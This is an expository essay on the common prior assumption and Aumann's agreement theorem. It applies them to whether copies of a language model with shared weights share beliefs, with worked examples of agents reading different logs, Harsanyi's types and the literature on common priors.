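# The common prior assumption, and whether AI copies with the same weights share beliefs

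## Priors, information, and what copies of a model have in common

The common prior assumption, a standard premise of economics and game theory, holds that rational agents start from the same probabilities, so if they later assign different probabilities to the same event, they must have learned different things. Economists call the view behind it the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. The assumption is an idealization for humans, who differ in upbringing and temperament. It seems to fit copies of one AI model better, since they all come from the same training.

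Suppose two copies of a language model investigate the same software failure. One puts the chance that the fault lies in module A at 80%, and the other at 20%. They may only have seen different evidence, or they may disagree in a way that sharing evidence would not resolve. Developers already create such situations on purpose. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page for an experimental feature of its coding assistant, includes a sample request about an app that quits after one message. The request starts five instances of the assistant, which investigate different explanations and try to disprove each other's.

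### Probability, choice and information

Bayesian theory treats belief as a matter of degree. An agent's subjective probability for an event is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's confidence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links this number to betting through the rule that an agent with probability 0.8 for an event should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The link is imperfect, because someone who loathes gambling may reasonably refuse the ticket.

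An agent's choices depend on its probabilities and on its utility function, which scores how good outcomes are. An expected-utility maximizer chooses so as to maximize the probability-weighted average of one utility function. Suppose a copy must decide whether to shut module A down, and let p be its probability that A is at fault. Leaving a faulty module running loses 2 units of utility, and shutting down a healthy one loses 1. The expected loss is then 2p from leaving A on and 1 − p from shutting it down, so shutting it down is better when p is above 1/3. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use the same arithmetic to test whether models act as if they held beliefs. They present one decision as a probability threshold of 33%, as a pair of errors with losses in a 2:1 ratio, and as a bet at 2:1 odds, because an expected-utility maximizer would treat the three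 alike.

Economists generally model information using the framework in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which starts from a set of possible states. Each state is a full description of everything relevant, so exactly one of them is true. Every agent has an information partition, which divides the set of states into non-overlapping cells that together cover the whole set. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states inside that cell apart.

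The prior consists of the probabilities an agent assigns before receiving its own information. The posterior consists of the probabilities it assigns after updating the prior on that information. If p is the prior and C is the cell the agent has learned, Bayes' rule gives the posterior for an event E as

p(E given C) = p(E and C) / p(C).

Conditioning on an event C means setting the probability of every state outside C to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. If one state in C was twice as probable as another beforehand, it still is afterwards. Agents have a common prior if conditioning a single probability distribution on each agent's information gives that agent's posterior.

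None of this settles what the prior should be, and Bayesians disagree about it. Some accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while others also require it to spread probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favor some of them.

### Two logs, two answers

Let the fault lie in module A or module B, each with prior probability 1/2. There are two logs, and each points to the right module 80% of the time. Wherever the fault is, an error in one log makes an error in the other no more or less likely. Copy 1 reads only the first log and copy 2 only the second. A state has to specify where the fault is and where each log points, which makes eight states with these prior probabilities:

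| Where the logs point | Fault in A | Fault in B |
|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Log 1 to A, log 2 to B | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Log 1 to B, log 2 to A | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both to B | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Suppose log 1 points to A and log 2 points to B. Copy 1's log leaves only the top two rows possible. Those rows add up to 0.5, of which 0.4 falls under "Fault in A", so its posterior for A is 0.8. Copy 2's log leaves the second and fourth rows, which also add up to 0.5, but only 0.1 falls under A, so its posterior is 0.2. A copy with both logs would be left with only the second row, which splits evenly, so its posterior would be 0.5.

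So two copies can report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for A while sharing every assumption about the failure, and each would move to 0.5 on reading the other's log. This equals the average of the two reports only because the example is symmetric. If both logs had pointed to A, each copy would report 0.8 and the average would also be 0.8, but a copy with both logs would report 0.32/0.34, or about 0.94.

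Aumann's paper ends with a similar example. Two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and gives probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss, while the other sees tails and gives 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their probability to 1/2.

### Same posterior, same prior, same information

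Saying that two copies "believe the same thing" can mean that they have the same posterior, the same prior or the same information, and none of these implies another.

Copies with the same posterior may have different evidence, for example if both logs point to A and each copy has read a different one. They may also have different priors. A copy that began at 0.8 and read nothing reports the same posterior as a copy that began at 0.5 and read one log. The same posterior can also rest on different amounts of evidence. With Aumann's coin, the posterior is 2/3 after one head in one toss and after three heads in four tosses.

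Copies with the same information can still reach different posteriors if their priors differ. Suppose both read log 1, which points to A, but one starts with a probability of 0.5 for A and the other with 0.2. A log that points to A multiplies the odds on A by four, so the first copy goes from 1:1 to 4:1, a posterior of 0.8, and the second goes from 1:4 to 1:1, a posterior of 0.5. The original example is the remaining case, in which the copies share a prior but reach different posteriors.

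Two agents with the same prior and the same information reach the same posterior if they update in the same way. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) points out that they can reach incompatible conclusions if they apply different updating rules. This matters for language models because nothing in their construction forces them to follow Bayes' rule.

We can check why the two copies disagree by giving each of them both logs. If they then both arrive at 0.5, they disagreed only because they had seen different evidence. If they still disagree, they have different priors or handle evidence differently.

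### How a model turns weights and context into a probability

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. In the longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Shorter stages then train the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, stress that prompting a finished model does not update its weights. Prompting changes only the context and the temporary activity inside the network.

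A copy, or instance, of a model is one run of it, and consists of the model's weights and a context. The context is all the text currently available to that run, including its instructions, retrieved memories, tool results and its own reasoning. All copies of a model therefore have the same weights but different contexts.

Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example of how a model continues the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network scores each candidate for the next word and converts the scores into probabilities: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program then draws one word at random using these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Setting it to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95.

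Because each token is drawn at random, two runs that begin with identical weights and an identical context can draw different tokens early on and then continue from different contexts. If the program always takes the most probable token instead, the same model and context should yield exactly the same text, but commercial services often produce different text even then. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, relays an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches, the batch size varies with the load, and the output can vary with the batch size.

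There are two common ways to turn a model's next-word probabilities into a probability that module A is at fault. A researcher can end the context with a question and compare the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, or can ask the model to write down a percentage. The two results may differ. Smolin and Wilder provide some reason to take the written percentage seriously. They gave several models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, with cases from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. They inferred a single underlying degree of belief from a model's answers and used it to predict the model's other answers. For the best models, one written percentage gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. For weak models, it predicted the other answers much less well.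 The study covers only yes-or-no unknowns and one-off decisions, but the two-log example also has that form.

### What can differ between copies

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, apply Aumann's set-up to language models almost unchanged. A state specifies the question, the true answer and a private signal for each model, such as extra text or the output of a tool. All models see the question, and each sees its own signal. Their predictions can then differ because they have different information or different beliefs. In the paper, copies of one base model that receive different contexts share a prior and differ only in information, while models with different designs or training data that see only the question differ only in belief. Luo and colleagues add that both differences often occur together in practice. In an experiment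 similar to the case of the two logs, they gave the relevant abstract for each medical research question to one randomly chosen copy out of 4, 8 or 12, and nothing extra to the rest.

The shared prior is an assumption of this framework. Identical weights guarantee only that every copy applies the same function from input to output, leaving aside random draws and server effects. A common prior also requires that the outputs for all contexts follow from conditioning one distribution on those contexts.

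Much of what enters a copy's context resembles a private signal. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history as parts of the context. A copy on a long job may also write notes to a file and load them later. When its context is nearly full, the software can replace the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary loses details that turn out to matter later. Two copies that once saw the same documents may thus retain different parts of them. Copies that work for a lead copy may each process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, so the lead receives something closer to a posterior than to a record of the evidence.

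In the coding teams from the opening example, all the instances load the same project files and skills, but the teammates do not receive the lead's conversation history. The teammates run on the lead's model by default, but a user can assign a different model to any of them, so they are not always copies in the sense used here.

Other parts of a context fit the model of states and partitions less well. A developer may tell one instance to play devil's advocate. The instruction changes what that instance writes about module A but is not evidence of where the fault is. Sampled reasoning is also hard to fit into the model. Smolin and Wilder expect copies with the same weights to share many beliefs, because training instills much of what a model knows, but they also expect copies to diverge when chance leads them through different chains of reasoning from the same starting text. Such copies have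 received the same outside information and differ only in how they have reasoned from it.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs that starts several agents on one question, each with its own news searches. Single runs were unstable, which the paper attributes to missed key information, too much weight on an incorrect base rate, and randomness in the model's output. A missed article is a difference in information, like an unread log. An agent that gives too much weight to a wrong base rate appears to have a different prior, even though it is another run of the same system. To settle disagreements, a supervisor agent reads the agents' reasoning, looks for the points in dispute and runs new searches on them, often to check a base rate.

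### Why the answer matters for groups of copies

Whether many copies act as one agent depends in part on whether they differ in their priors or only in their information. In the shutdown decision, a copy shuts module A down if its probability of a fault is above 1/3. Suppose both copies also have the same utility function, which is a separate assumption about their goals. With one log each, copy 1 assigns a fault probability 0.8 and shuts the module down, while copy 2 assigns it 0.2 and leaves the module running. No single probability of a fault fits both choices. But if the copies share a prior and exchange logs, both move to 0.5 and choose the shutdown, so one probability and one utility function describe the pair. Theorems about when a group of expected-utility maximizers behaves like a single one depend on similar conditions.

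Suppose instead that copy 2 had started at 0.2. The evidence in the two logs cancels out, so once the copies have shared both logs, copy 1 is at 0.5 and copy 2 is back at 0.2. One still shuts the module down and the other still leaves it running, and neither has another log to read.

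## The case for and against assuming a common prior

Economists debate whether rational agents can pool all their evidence and still disagree, like the copies that remained at 0.5 and 0.2. The common prior assumption entered game theory in the 1960s to make a class of games tractable, and its defenders later presented it as a requirement of rationality. Several of the arguments for it justify using it to simplify models better than they justify requiring it of rational agents.

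### Harsanyi's types

Game theory before Harsanyi dealt almost entirely with games whose rules all the players know, such as poker. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, but they all know the deck and the value of each hand. In a price war between two firms, by contrast, neither firm knows the other's costs, so neither knows what the other stands to gain from a given price. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, calls this a game with incomplete information.

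Such games seem to lead to an infinite regress. Firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on. A model that represents this directly needs a probability distribution over costs, then a distribution over such distributions, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory had made so little progress.

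He avoided it by giving each player a type, which sums up everything private about that player: its costs, its finances and what it knows about its rival. The game begins with a lottery that draws a type for every player from one joint distribution. All the players know this distribution, but each sees only its own type. Suppose each firm's costs are either low or high, with these joint probabilities:

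| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm 1 high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If firm 1 has low costs, it knows the first row applies, so it gives probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to firm 2 having low costs too. By the same calculation, a low-cost firm 2 would give probability 0.8 to firm 1 having low costs, and a high-cost firm 2 would give 0.2. Firm 1 therefore thinks there is an 80% chance that firm 2's probability is 0.8 and a 20% chance that it is 0.2. The third and all higher orders of belief follow from the same four numbers, so they don't have to be specified separately.

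The price war now has the same structure as poker. *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, a set of lecture slides (Morris, 2018), compares a type to a hand of cards. Morris also complains that although Harsanyi's device can represent any beliefs about beliefs, economists mostly used it with a few simple types, which implicitly brought back strong assumptions about what the players know of each other.

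The device requires that a single table produce the beliefs of every type, a property that Harsanyi calls consistency. Some sets of beliefs lack this property. Suppose a low-cost firm 2 assigned probability 0.9, rather than 0.8, to firm 1 having low costs, and all the other beliefs stayed the same. A low-cost firm 1 considers "both low" four times as probable as "only firm 1 low", and a high-cost firm 2 considers "both high" four times as probable as "only firm 1 low". "Both low" and "both high" must then be equally probable. A high-cost firm 1 considers "both high" four times as probable as "only firm 2 low", so "both low" must also be four times as probable as "only firm 2 low". But a low-cost firm 2 now considers it nine times as probable, so no single table can produce the beliefs of all four types.

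Harsanyi extended the theory to inconsistent beliefs, but he advised modelers to use a consistent model unless they had a special reason not to. This advice makes the common prior a default for economists, but it does not by itself imply that firms with inconsistent beliefs have made a mistake.

### Aumann's account of rational play

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, made the common prior part of an account of how rational players act. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to everything, including other people's choices, so Aumann lets each state specify what every player does as well as what every player knows. He proves that if the players have a common prior, and each player in every state chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its information, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. A correlated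 equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player, on learning its own action, expects to gain by choosing a different one.

One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two players each choose to yield or to insist. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the three combinations in which at least one player yields have probability 1/3 each. A player who is meant to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, and so expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from yielding and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from insisting. A player who is meant to insist is sure that the other will yield, and gets 7 by insisting and 6 by yielding. Neither player has a reason to deviate, and each gets 5 on average.

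Aumann acknowledges that the common prior is the only element of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. He points out that economists adopt it whenever they write "let p be the probability" without saying whose probability it is. He therefore defends it in a separate section of the paper.

### Same information, same beliefs

Aumann's central argument is that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

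Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists treat probabilities so differently from utilities. Most economists rely on the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 how to derive each agent's utilities and probabilities from that agent's own choices. Economists accept that two rational people can have different tastes, so it is not obvious why the same people should need the same prior.

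Aumann had raised this question himself, in nearly the same words. His answer is that it makes sense to call a probability estimate unbiased, but not a taste, which is what a utility expresses. People criticize each other for wishful thinking, and they ask experts how likely something is but not what they should enjoy. Savage also wanted to keep personal elements out of probability as far as possible, and wrote that his view left no room for optimism or pessimism in a person's judgment.

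This reply gives good reason to hold probabilities to a standard that does not apply to tastes, but it does not show that only one prior meets that standard. Experts with the same data sometimes disagree, and we do not usually conclude that one of them is guilty of wishful thinking.

Probabilities are also hard to separate from utilities. Hanson's blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* notes that expected utility is a sum of products of probability and utility, so one factor can go up and the other down without changing any decision. For example, one agent might give an event probability 1/2, while another gives it 1/4 but cares twice as much about outcomes if the event happens and two-thirds as much if it does not. The products are the same (1/4 × 2 = 1/2 and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2), so the agents make the same choices. An economist who may adjust utilities freely can therefore attribute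 either a common prior or different priors to any two agents. Hanson responds that calling an event unlikely means something different from saying that we care little about what happens if it occurs, so we are not free to trade one against the other.

A more basic problem is that no two people have ever had the same information. Aumann counts upbringing and even genetic makeup as information. But if genes are information, the prior has to belong to something that existed before it had any genes. Gilboa (1992) records in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* that Aumann accepted this consequence in a 1985 draft of his paper. Aumann described "empty shells", reasoners that do not yet know which person they will become, and argued that they must all have the same prior because nothing distinguishes one from another.

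Aumann dropped the argument after finding a flaw in it, which Gilboa explains by treating the shells as computer programs. Suppose two identical programs, a and b, both contain the statement "I am smarter." Program a is then certain that a is smarter than b, while program b is certain that b is smarter than a. Their beliefs about the world differ because "I" refers to a different program in each. Replacing "I" with a name does not help, since each program would then need another line stating which one it is, and the programs would no longer be identical. Gilboa also objects that the argument takes sameness as the default, when one could equally require a reason for the shells to be alike.

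Gilboa's example is another reason not to infer that AI copies have a common prior just because they share weights, though it produces disagreement only about the copies themselves.

### Free priors and sharp predictions

A second defense is practical. If each player can have any prior at all, economists can explain almost any behavior and predict almost nothing. Aumann illustrates this with a game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. The table gives the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

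| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top and left are the safe choices, since top guarantees the row player at least 1 and left limits the column player's loss to 1. With a common prior, rational players choose them. Suppose instead that the row player always expects a match (middle with center, or bottom with right) with probability 2/3, while the column player expects a mismatch with probability 2/3. The row player then expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3 from middle or bottom, which is more than the 2 available from top when the column player avoids left. The column player also expects to win 3, so both are maximizing expected utility and expect to profit, even though their winnings must sum to zero.

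Aumann notes that if players' priors can differ, then in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions, suitable priors can give each player an expected payoff as close as we like to the highest one available. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Ziv Hellman, a game theorist, reports that economists often justify the common prior as a way to rule out such results, and quotes Larry Samuelson's remark that differing priors can generate "virtually any outcome."

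This is a reason to be careful with models that allow different priors, but it is not evidence that people share a prior. The freedom also disappears once a modeler specifies the players' priors. Aumann himself mentions a notable exception to economists' habit of assuming common priors, Michael Harrison and David Kreps's 1978 model of stock-market speculation, in which investors have different expectations.

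### Convergence through shared experience

The third defense is that people may start with different priors, but experience will bring their beliefs together. According to Aumann, Savage liked to point out that after enough observations all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions. In the faulty software example, suppose one agent starts at 0.5 for module A and the other at 0.2, and both believe that each log is right 80% of the time. Once they have read five more logs pointing to A than to B, they are at 0.999 and 0.996. The first agent's odds on A are still four times the second's, but that hardly matters when both are nearly certain.

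David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. If two agents watch the same sequence of observations and their priors give probability zero to the same events, each can be certain in advance that the two agents' probabilities for the whole future of the sequence will become arbitrarily close as the observations accumulate.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers only what the agents will eventually observe. Suppose they do not know whether the logs are sound and right 70% of the time, or corrupted by a bug and right only 30% of the time. After reading thousands of logs, both agents find that 70% point to A. Either the fault is in A and the logs are sound, or the fault is in B and the logs are corrupt. If both agents started with probability 0.5 for each module, an agent that initially gave 0.9 to the logs being sound ends at 0.9 for A, while one that gave 0.5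 ends at 0.5. Reading more logs will not help, because the logs can show only how often they point to A, which both agents already know. The theorem still holds, since both agents expect about 70% of future logs to point to A, but they continue to disagree about which module is at fault.

Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that even slight doubt about how evidence relates to the truth can keep people disagreeing. Two agents who are each almost certain how reliable the signals are can still disagree widely after seeing infinitely many of them. This can happen when the observed frequency of signals is one that both agents considered very unlikely. They then have to choose between two unlikely explanations, and small differences in how unlikely they first thought each one was can lead them to very different conclusions.

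Learning therefore supports a common prior where people share plenty of evidence and agree on how to interpret it. It gives much less support on questions where they also disagree about which sources to trust. Even in the first case, learning explains why experienced agents come to hold similar beliefs, but it doesn't show whether rationality required them to start with similar beliefs.

### Whether there was ever a prior stage

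Harsanyi conceded that his model seems to imply a period, however short, in which players do not know their own types. For example, a firm in a price war would not yet know its own costs. He called this unrealistic but thought it made very little difference to the basic form of the model. He also described an alternative, suggested by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that treats each possible type as a separate player who knows its type from the outset.

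Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that the missing period is a serious problem when the common prior is treated as a claim about rationality. Gul considers two interpretations of Aumann's model. In the first, the states only encode the players' actual beliefs about the world and about each other. The prior stage is then meaningless, and Gul concludes that a common prior cannot be interpreted. In the second, the players really did have beliefs before they received any information. Gul calls this interpretation distinctively non-Bayesian. Gilboa's discussion of empty shells suggests one reason for thinking so. Savage derives probabilities from preferences, and it is hard to say what preferences an agent has before it has a particular identity.

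Aumann had partly anticipated the objection in 1987. His model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer who does not know what any player has learned. Each player has to take this viewpoint too, because the other players do not know which signal it received, and to work out what they believe it must consider signals it knows it did not get. In his 1998 reply to Gul, Aumann restated the assumption as the idea that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information, in a passage that Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) quotes as typical of his view. Stated this way, the assumption constrains the beliefs that agents have now and does not require an earlier moment. Lederman adds that this rationale supports only the claim that rational agents update from a common prior, not the claim that they know what that prior is.

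Aumann's side has the stronger argument about whether the assumption is meaningful without a prior stage. In the price war, we compared the current beliefs of four types and found that no single table fits a low-cost firm 2 at 0.9, without asking what anyone believed earlier. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, uses a theorem by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir to conclude that, in general, agents' actual beliefs about the world, about each other's beliefs and so on determine whether those beliefs could have come from a common prior. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, address the same worry by characterizing local versions of the assumption for situations with no prior stage.

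Gul's objection has more force against the justification for the common prior. If nobody ever held such a prior, we cannot defend it by saying that the players once shared it and then learned different things. We need some other reason why their present beliefs should be consistent with one. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defense purely formal for this reason, and finds it hard to say what the assumption means in substance.

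### How often beliefs fit a common prior

The beliefs of the two firms also show how demanding the assumption is. Each of the four types assigns a probability to the other firm having low costs. Under a common prior, any three of these probabilities determine the fourth. If we picked all four at random, the chance that they fit a common prior would be zero.

In *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, Nyarko (2010) proves that, in general, the beliefs that fit a common prior have measure zero among all the beliefs the types could have. Adding players makes the fit rarer still. If each player has two possible types, a prior for two players contains three free numbers and the types' beliefs contain four. With three players the figures are 7 and 18, and with ten players they are 1,023 and 10,220. Nyarko shows that the ratio of the first number to the second goes to zero as players are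 added.

*How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) finds that how often agents' beliefs fit a common prior depends on how their information overlaps. Suppose there are four states, and agent 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2 or state 3 from state 4, while agent 2 cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Agent 1's beliefs fix the ratio of the probabilities of states 1 and 2 and the ratio for states 3 and 4, and agent 2's beliefs fix the ratio for states 2 and 3. If agent 1 considers state 2 twice as probable as state 1 and state 4 half as probable as state 3, and agent 2 considers state 3 three times as probable as state 2, the common prior is proportional to 1, 2, 6 and 3. Other ratios would also give a common prior, because the comparisons link the states in a line. In the price war, the comparisons form a loop, so the last one can contradict the others.

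Hellman and Samet call the first kind of information structure tight, meaning that any further information for either agent would create new common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With a finite number of states, every set of beliefs fits a common prior if the structure is tight. If it is not tight, the sets of beliefs that fit a common prior are so rare that a slight change to one will typically leave it without a common prior. For two agents whose information links all the states, the structure is tight exactly when their partitions have one more cell in total than there are states. The line of four states has five cells, so it is tight. The price war has four states and four cells, and the example of the two logs has eight states and four cells, so neither is tight.

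These results describe what to expect if beliefs arise independently of each other, but they don't establish that beliefs do arise that way. Two clocks chosen at random almost never show exactly the same time, unless both are set by the same radio signal. The rarity of common priors mainly shifts the burden of proof, since anyone who assumes one should be able to identify a shared cause that would make the priors match.

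Lipman's result seems to support the opposite conclusion. He shows that if agents' priors give positive probability to the same states, no finite number of orders of belief can rule out a common prior. In his example, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives probability 2/3 to the low value and a potential buyer gives 1/3, and neither has any private information. The owner therefore values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer at 5/3, and they openly disagree.

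We can imitate this disagreement using a common prior over eight equally likely states. The asset is worth 1 in states L1 to L4 and 2 in states H1 to H4. The agents have these information partitions:

| Agent | Cells |
|---|---|
| Owner | {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2}, {H3, H4} |
| Buyer | {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4}, {L3, L4} |

Suppose the true state is L1. The owner considers L1, L2 and H1 possible, and so assigns probability 2/3 to the low value. The buyer considers L1, H1 and H2 possible, and so assigns it 1/3. In all three states that the owner considers possible, the buyer's probability is 1/3, so the owner is sure of the buyer's belief. The buyer is likewise sure of the owner's. The first two orders of belief are therefore the same as in the original disagreement. The third order differs because the owner thinks the state may be L2, in which case the buyer would think it may be H3, where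 the owner would be certain that the asset is worth 2. By using more states, Lipman can move the first difference to any higher order, but he cannot remove it.

Common priors can thus be extremely rare, yet every case of differing priors can have a common-prior imitation close to it, much as fractions make up a negligible share of all numbers but lie arbitrarily close to each of them. (Lipman has reservations about this sense of "close".) The result also weakens the complaint that a model with freely chosen priors can explain anything, because a modeler who insists on a common prior but chooses the agents' information freely can reproduce the same beliefs to any finite order. Common-prior models must therefore get much of their sharpness from limits on information or from facts that are common knowledge, which is why Aumann's agreement theorem and the betting test for a common prior both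 rely on common knowledge. An experimenter who controls what each agent sees is in a better position, because they can give both agents the same evidence.

### Where priors come from

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues for common priors from the fact that something caused each agent to have its prior, rather than from the claim that the same information should produce the same beliefs. An agent's beliefs about where its prior came from can count against that prior. For example, if you learned that you were firmly convinced that fleas sing because an experimenter had physically altered your brain, you might well think it irrational to keep that conviction.

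Standard models leave no room for such beliefs, because every agent in them is always certain of everyone's prior. Hanson therefore adds an earlier, imaginary stage at which an agent does not yet know which priors it and the others will receive. The agent's probabilities at this stage, its pre-prior, cover both ordinary events and the assignment of priors to agents. Different agents may have different pre-priors. Hanson imposes one condition, called pre-rationality. For agent 1 with pre-prior q, it requires that

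q(E given that agent 1 gets prior p₁ and agent 2 gets prior p₂) = p₁(E).

In other words, an agent that takes account of how the priors were handed out should arrive at the prior it actually has.

Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but the first gives a probability of 0.8 that the universe is infinite and the second gives 0.2. Pre-rationality requires the first astronomer to assign an infinite universe a probability of 0.8 given the actual assignment of priors, and 0.2 given that the two priors are swapped. So the first astronomer must believe that a swap would go together with a change in how likely the universe is to be infinite. If the size of the universe had nothing to do with who received which prior, the two probabilities would have to be equal, and the astronomers would not disagree.

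The second astronomer must believe the same about their own prior. Each must think that their own prior is correlated with the truth, and that the other's is correlated with it only to the extent that it varies with their own. This is hard to reconcile with what we know about how people come to differ. If a gene for optimism existed, siblings would inherit it by the same random process, and neither would be more likely to get it in a world where optimism was justified. Hanson makes a similar point about attitudes that children copy from adults. People who satisfy pre-rationality and accept such accounts of their own differences must have the same prior.

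This improves on the empty shells argument because it does not assume that agents begin alike, only that each agent's own beliefs are consistent. Its weak point is the pre-rationality condition. Hanson describes the earlier stage as counterfactual, and someone who follows Gul in rejecting a prior stage will object to a stage before it too. The condition also does not fully determine what an agent should believe. An astronomer who accepts that both priors came from a blind genetic lottery has learned that keeping 0.8 is a mistake, but Hanson's equation does not specify whether to move to 0.2, 0.5 or some other number.

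## Aumann's agreement theorem and the betting test for a common prior

Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents who share a prior cannot assign different probabilities to an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. In the 1990s several economists proved a kind of converse, which uses bets to show when agents have no common prior.

### Common knowledge

Common knowledge involves infinitely many levels of agents knowing what the others know. Nobody can check these levels one at a time, but we can use the information partitions instead. We start with the true state and add every state that agent 1 cannot tell apart from it. We then add every state that agent 2 cannot tell apart from any of those, and keep alternating between the two agents until there are no new states to add. Each step covers one more level of what the agents know about each other's knowledge.

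The resulting set is a cell of the meet, the finest partition in which every cell consists of whole cells of each agent's partition. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state of that cell.

In the two-log example, copy 1 has read that log 1 points to module A, and copy 2 has read that log 2 points to module B. Copy 1 cannot rule out that log 2 points to A, and if log 2 did point to A, copy 2 could not rule out that log 1 points to B. The cell therefore contains all eight states. The copies have common knowledge that each log is right 80% of the time, because this holds in every state. They do not have common knowledge that copy 1's posterior is 0.8.

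Common knowledge requires more than each agent knowing the other's probability. In state L1 of Lipman's example, the owner and the buyer each know that the owner gives probability 2/3 to the asset's low value and the buyer gives it 1/3. But these probabilities are not common knowledge, because the cell of the meet again contains all eight states, including H3, where the owner would be certain that the asset has its high value.

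### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The proof takes only a few lines, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they first read the paper as students, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result.

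Let p be the common prior, E the event, and q₁ and q₂ the two agents' posteriors for E. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. M consists of whole cells of agent 1's partition, which we can call C₁, C₂ and so on. Since it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is q₁, it must be q₁ in every one of these cells. By the definition of a posterior, each cell Cᵢ then satisfies

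p(E and Cᵢ) = q₁ × p(Cᵢ).

The cells do not overlap and together make up M, so adding up these equations gives

p(E and M) = q₁ × p(M).

So q₁ = p(E given M). The set M also consists of whole cells of agent 2's partition, so q₂ = p(E given M) by the same argument. The two posteriors are therefore equal.

The common prior matters only in the last step of the argument. If the agents had different priors, each agent's posterior would still equal its own prior probability of E given M, but these probabilities could differ.

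### How agents reach agreement

Aumann's theorem describes agents whose posteriors are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed how agents can make their posteriors common knowledge by taking turns announcing them. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior, and conditions on the remaining states.

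With the two logs, copy 1 first reports 0.8. It would have reported 0.2 if log 1 had pointed to B, so copy 2 can infer that log 1 points to A. Copy 2 now has the evidence of both logs and reports 0.5. If log 2 had also pointed to A, copy 2 would have reported 0.94, so copy 1 can infer that log 2 points to B. Copy 1 then moves to 0.5 as well, and the copies agree.

An announcement can matter even when the listener already knew what it would be. In Lipman's example, the buyer knows before the owner speaks that the owner will announce 2/3. But the announcement makes it common knowledge that the state is not H3 or H4, where the owner would have announced 0. The owner also expected the buyer's answer of 1/3, but it now lets the owner rule out L2, because with H3 and H4 excluded, a buyer in L2 would have been certain of the low value. This leaves the owner with L1 and H1, which are equally likely,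 so the owner announces 1/2. The owner would have announced 0 in H2, so the buyer rules out H2 and also moves to 1/2.

With finitely many states, announcements can rule out states only finitely many times. Once they stop ruling out states, both posteriors are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem the posteriors are equal.

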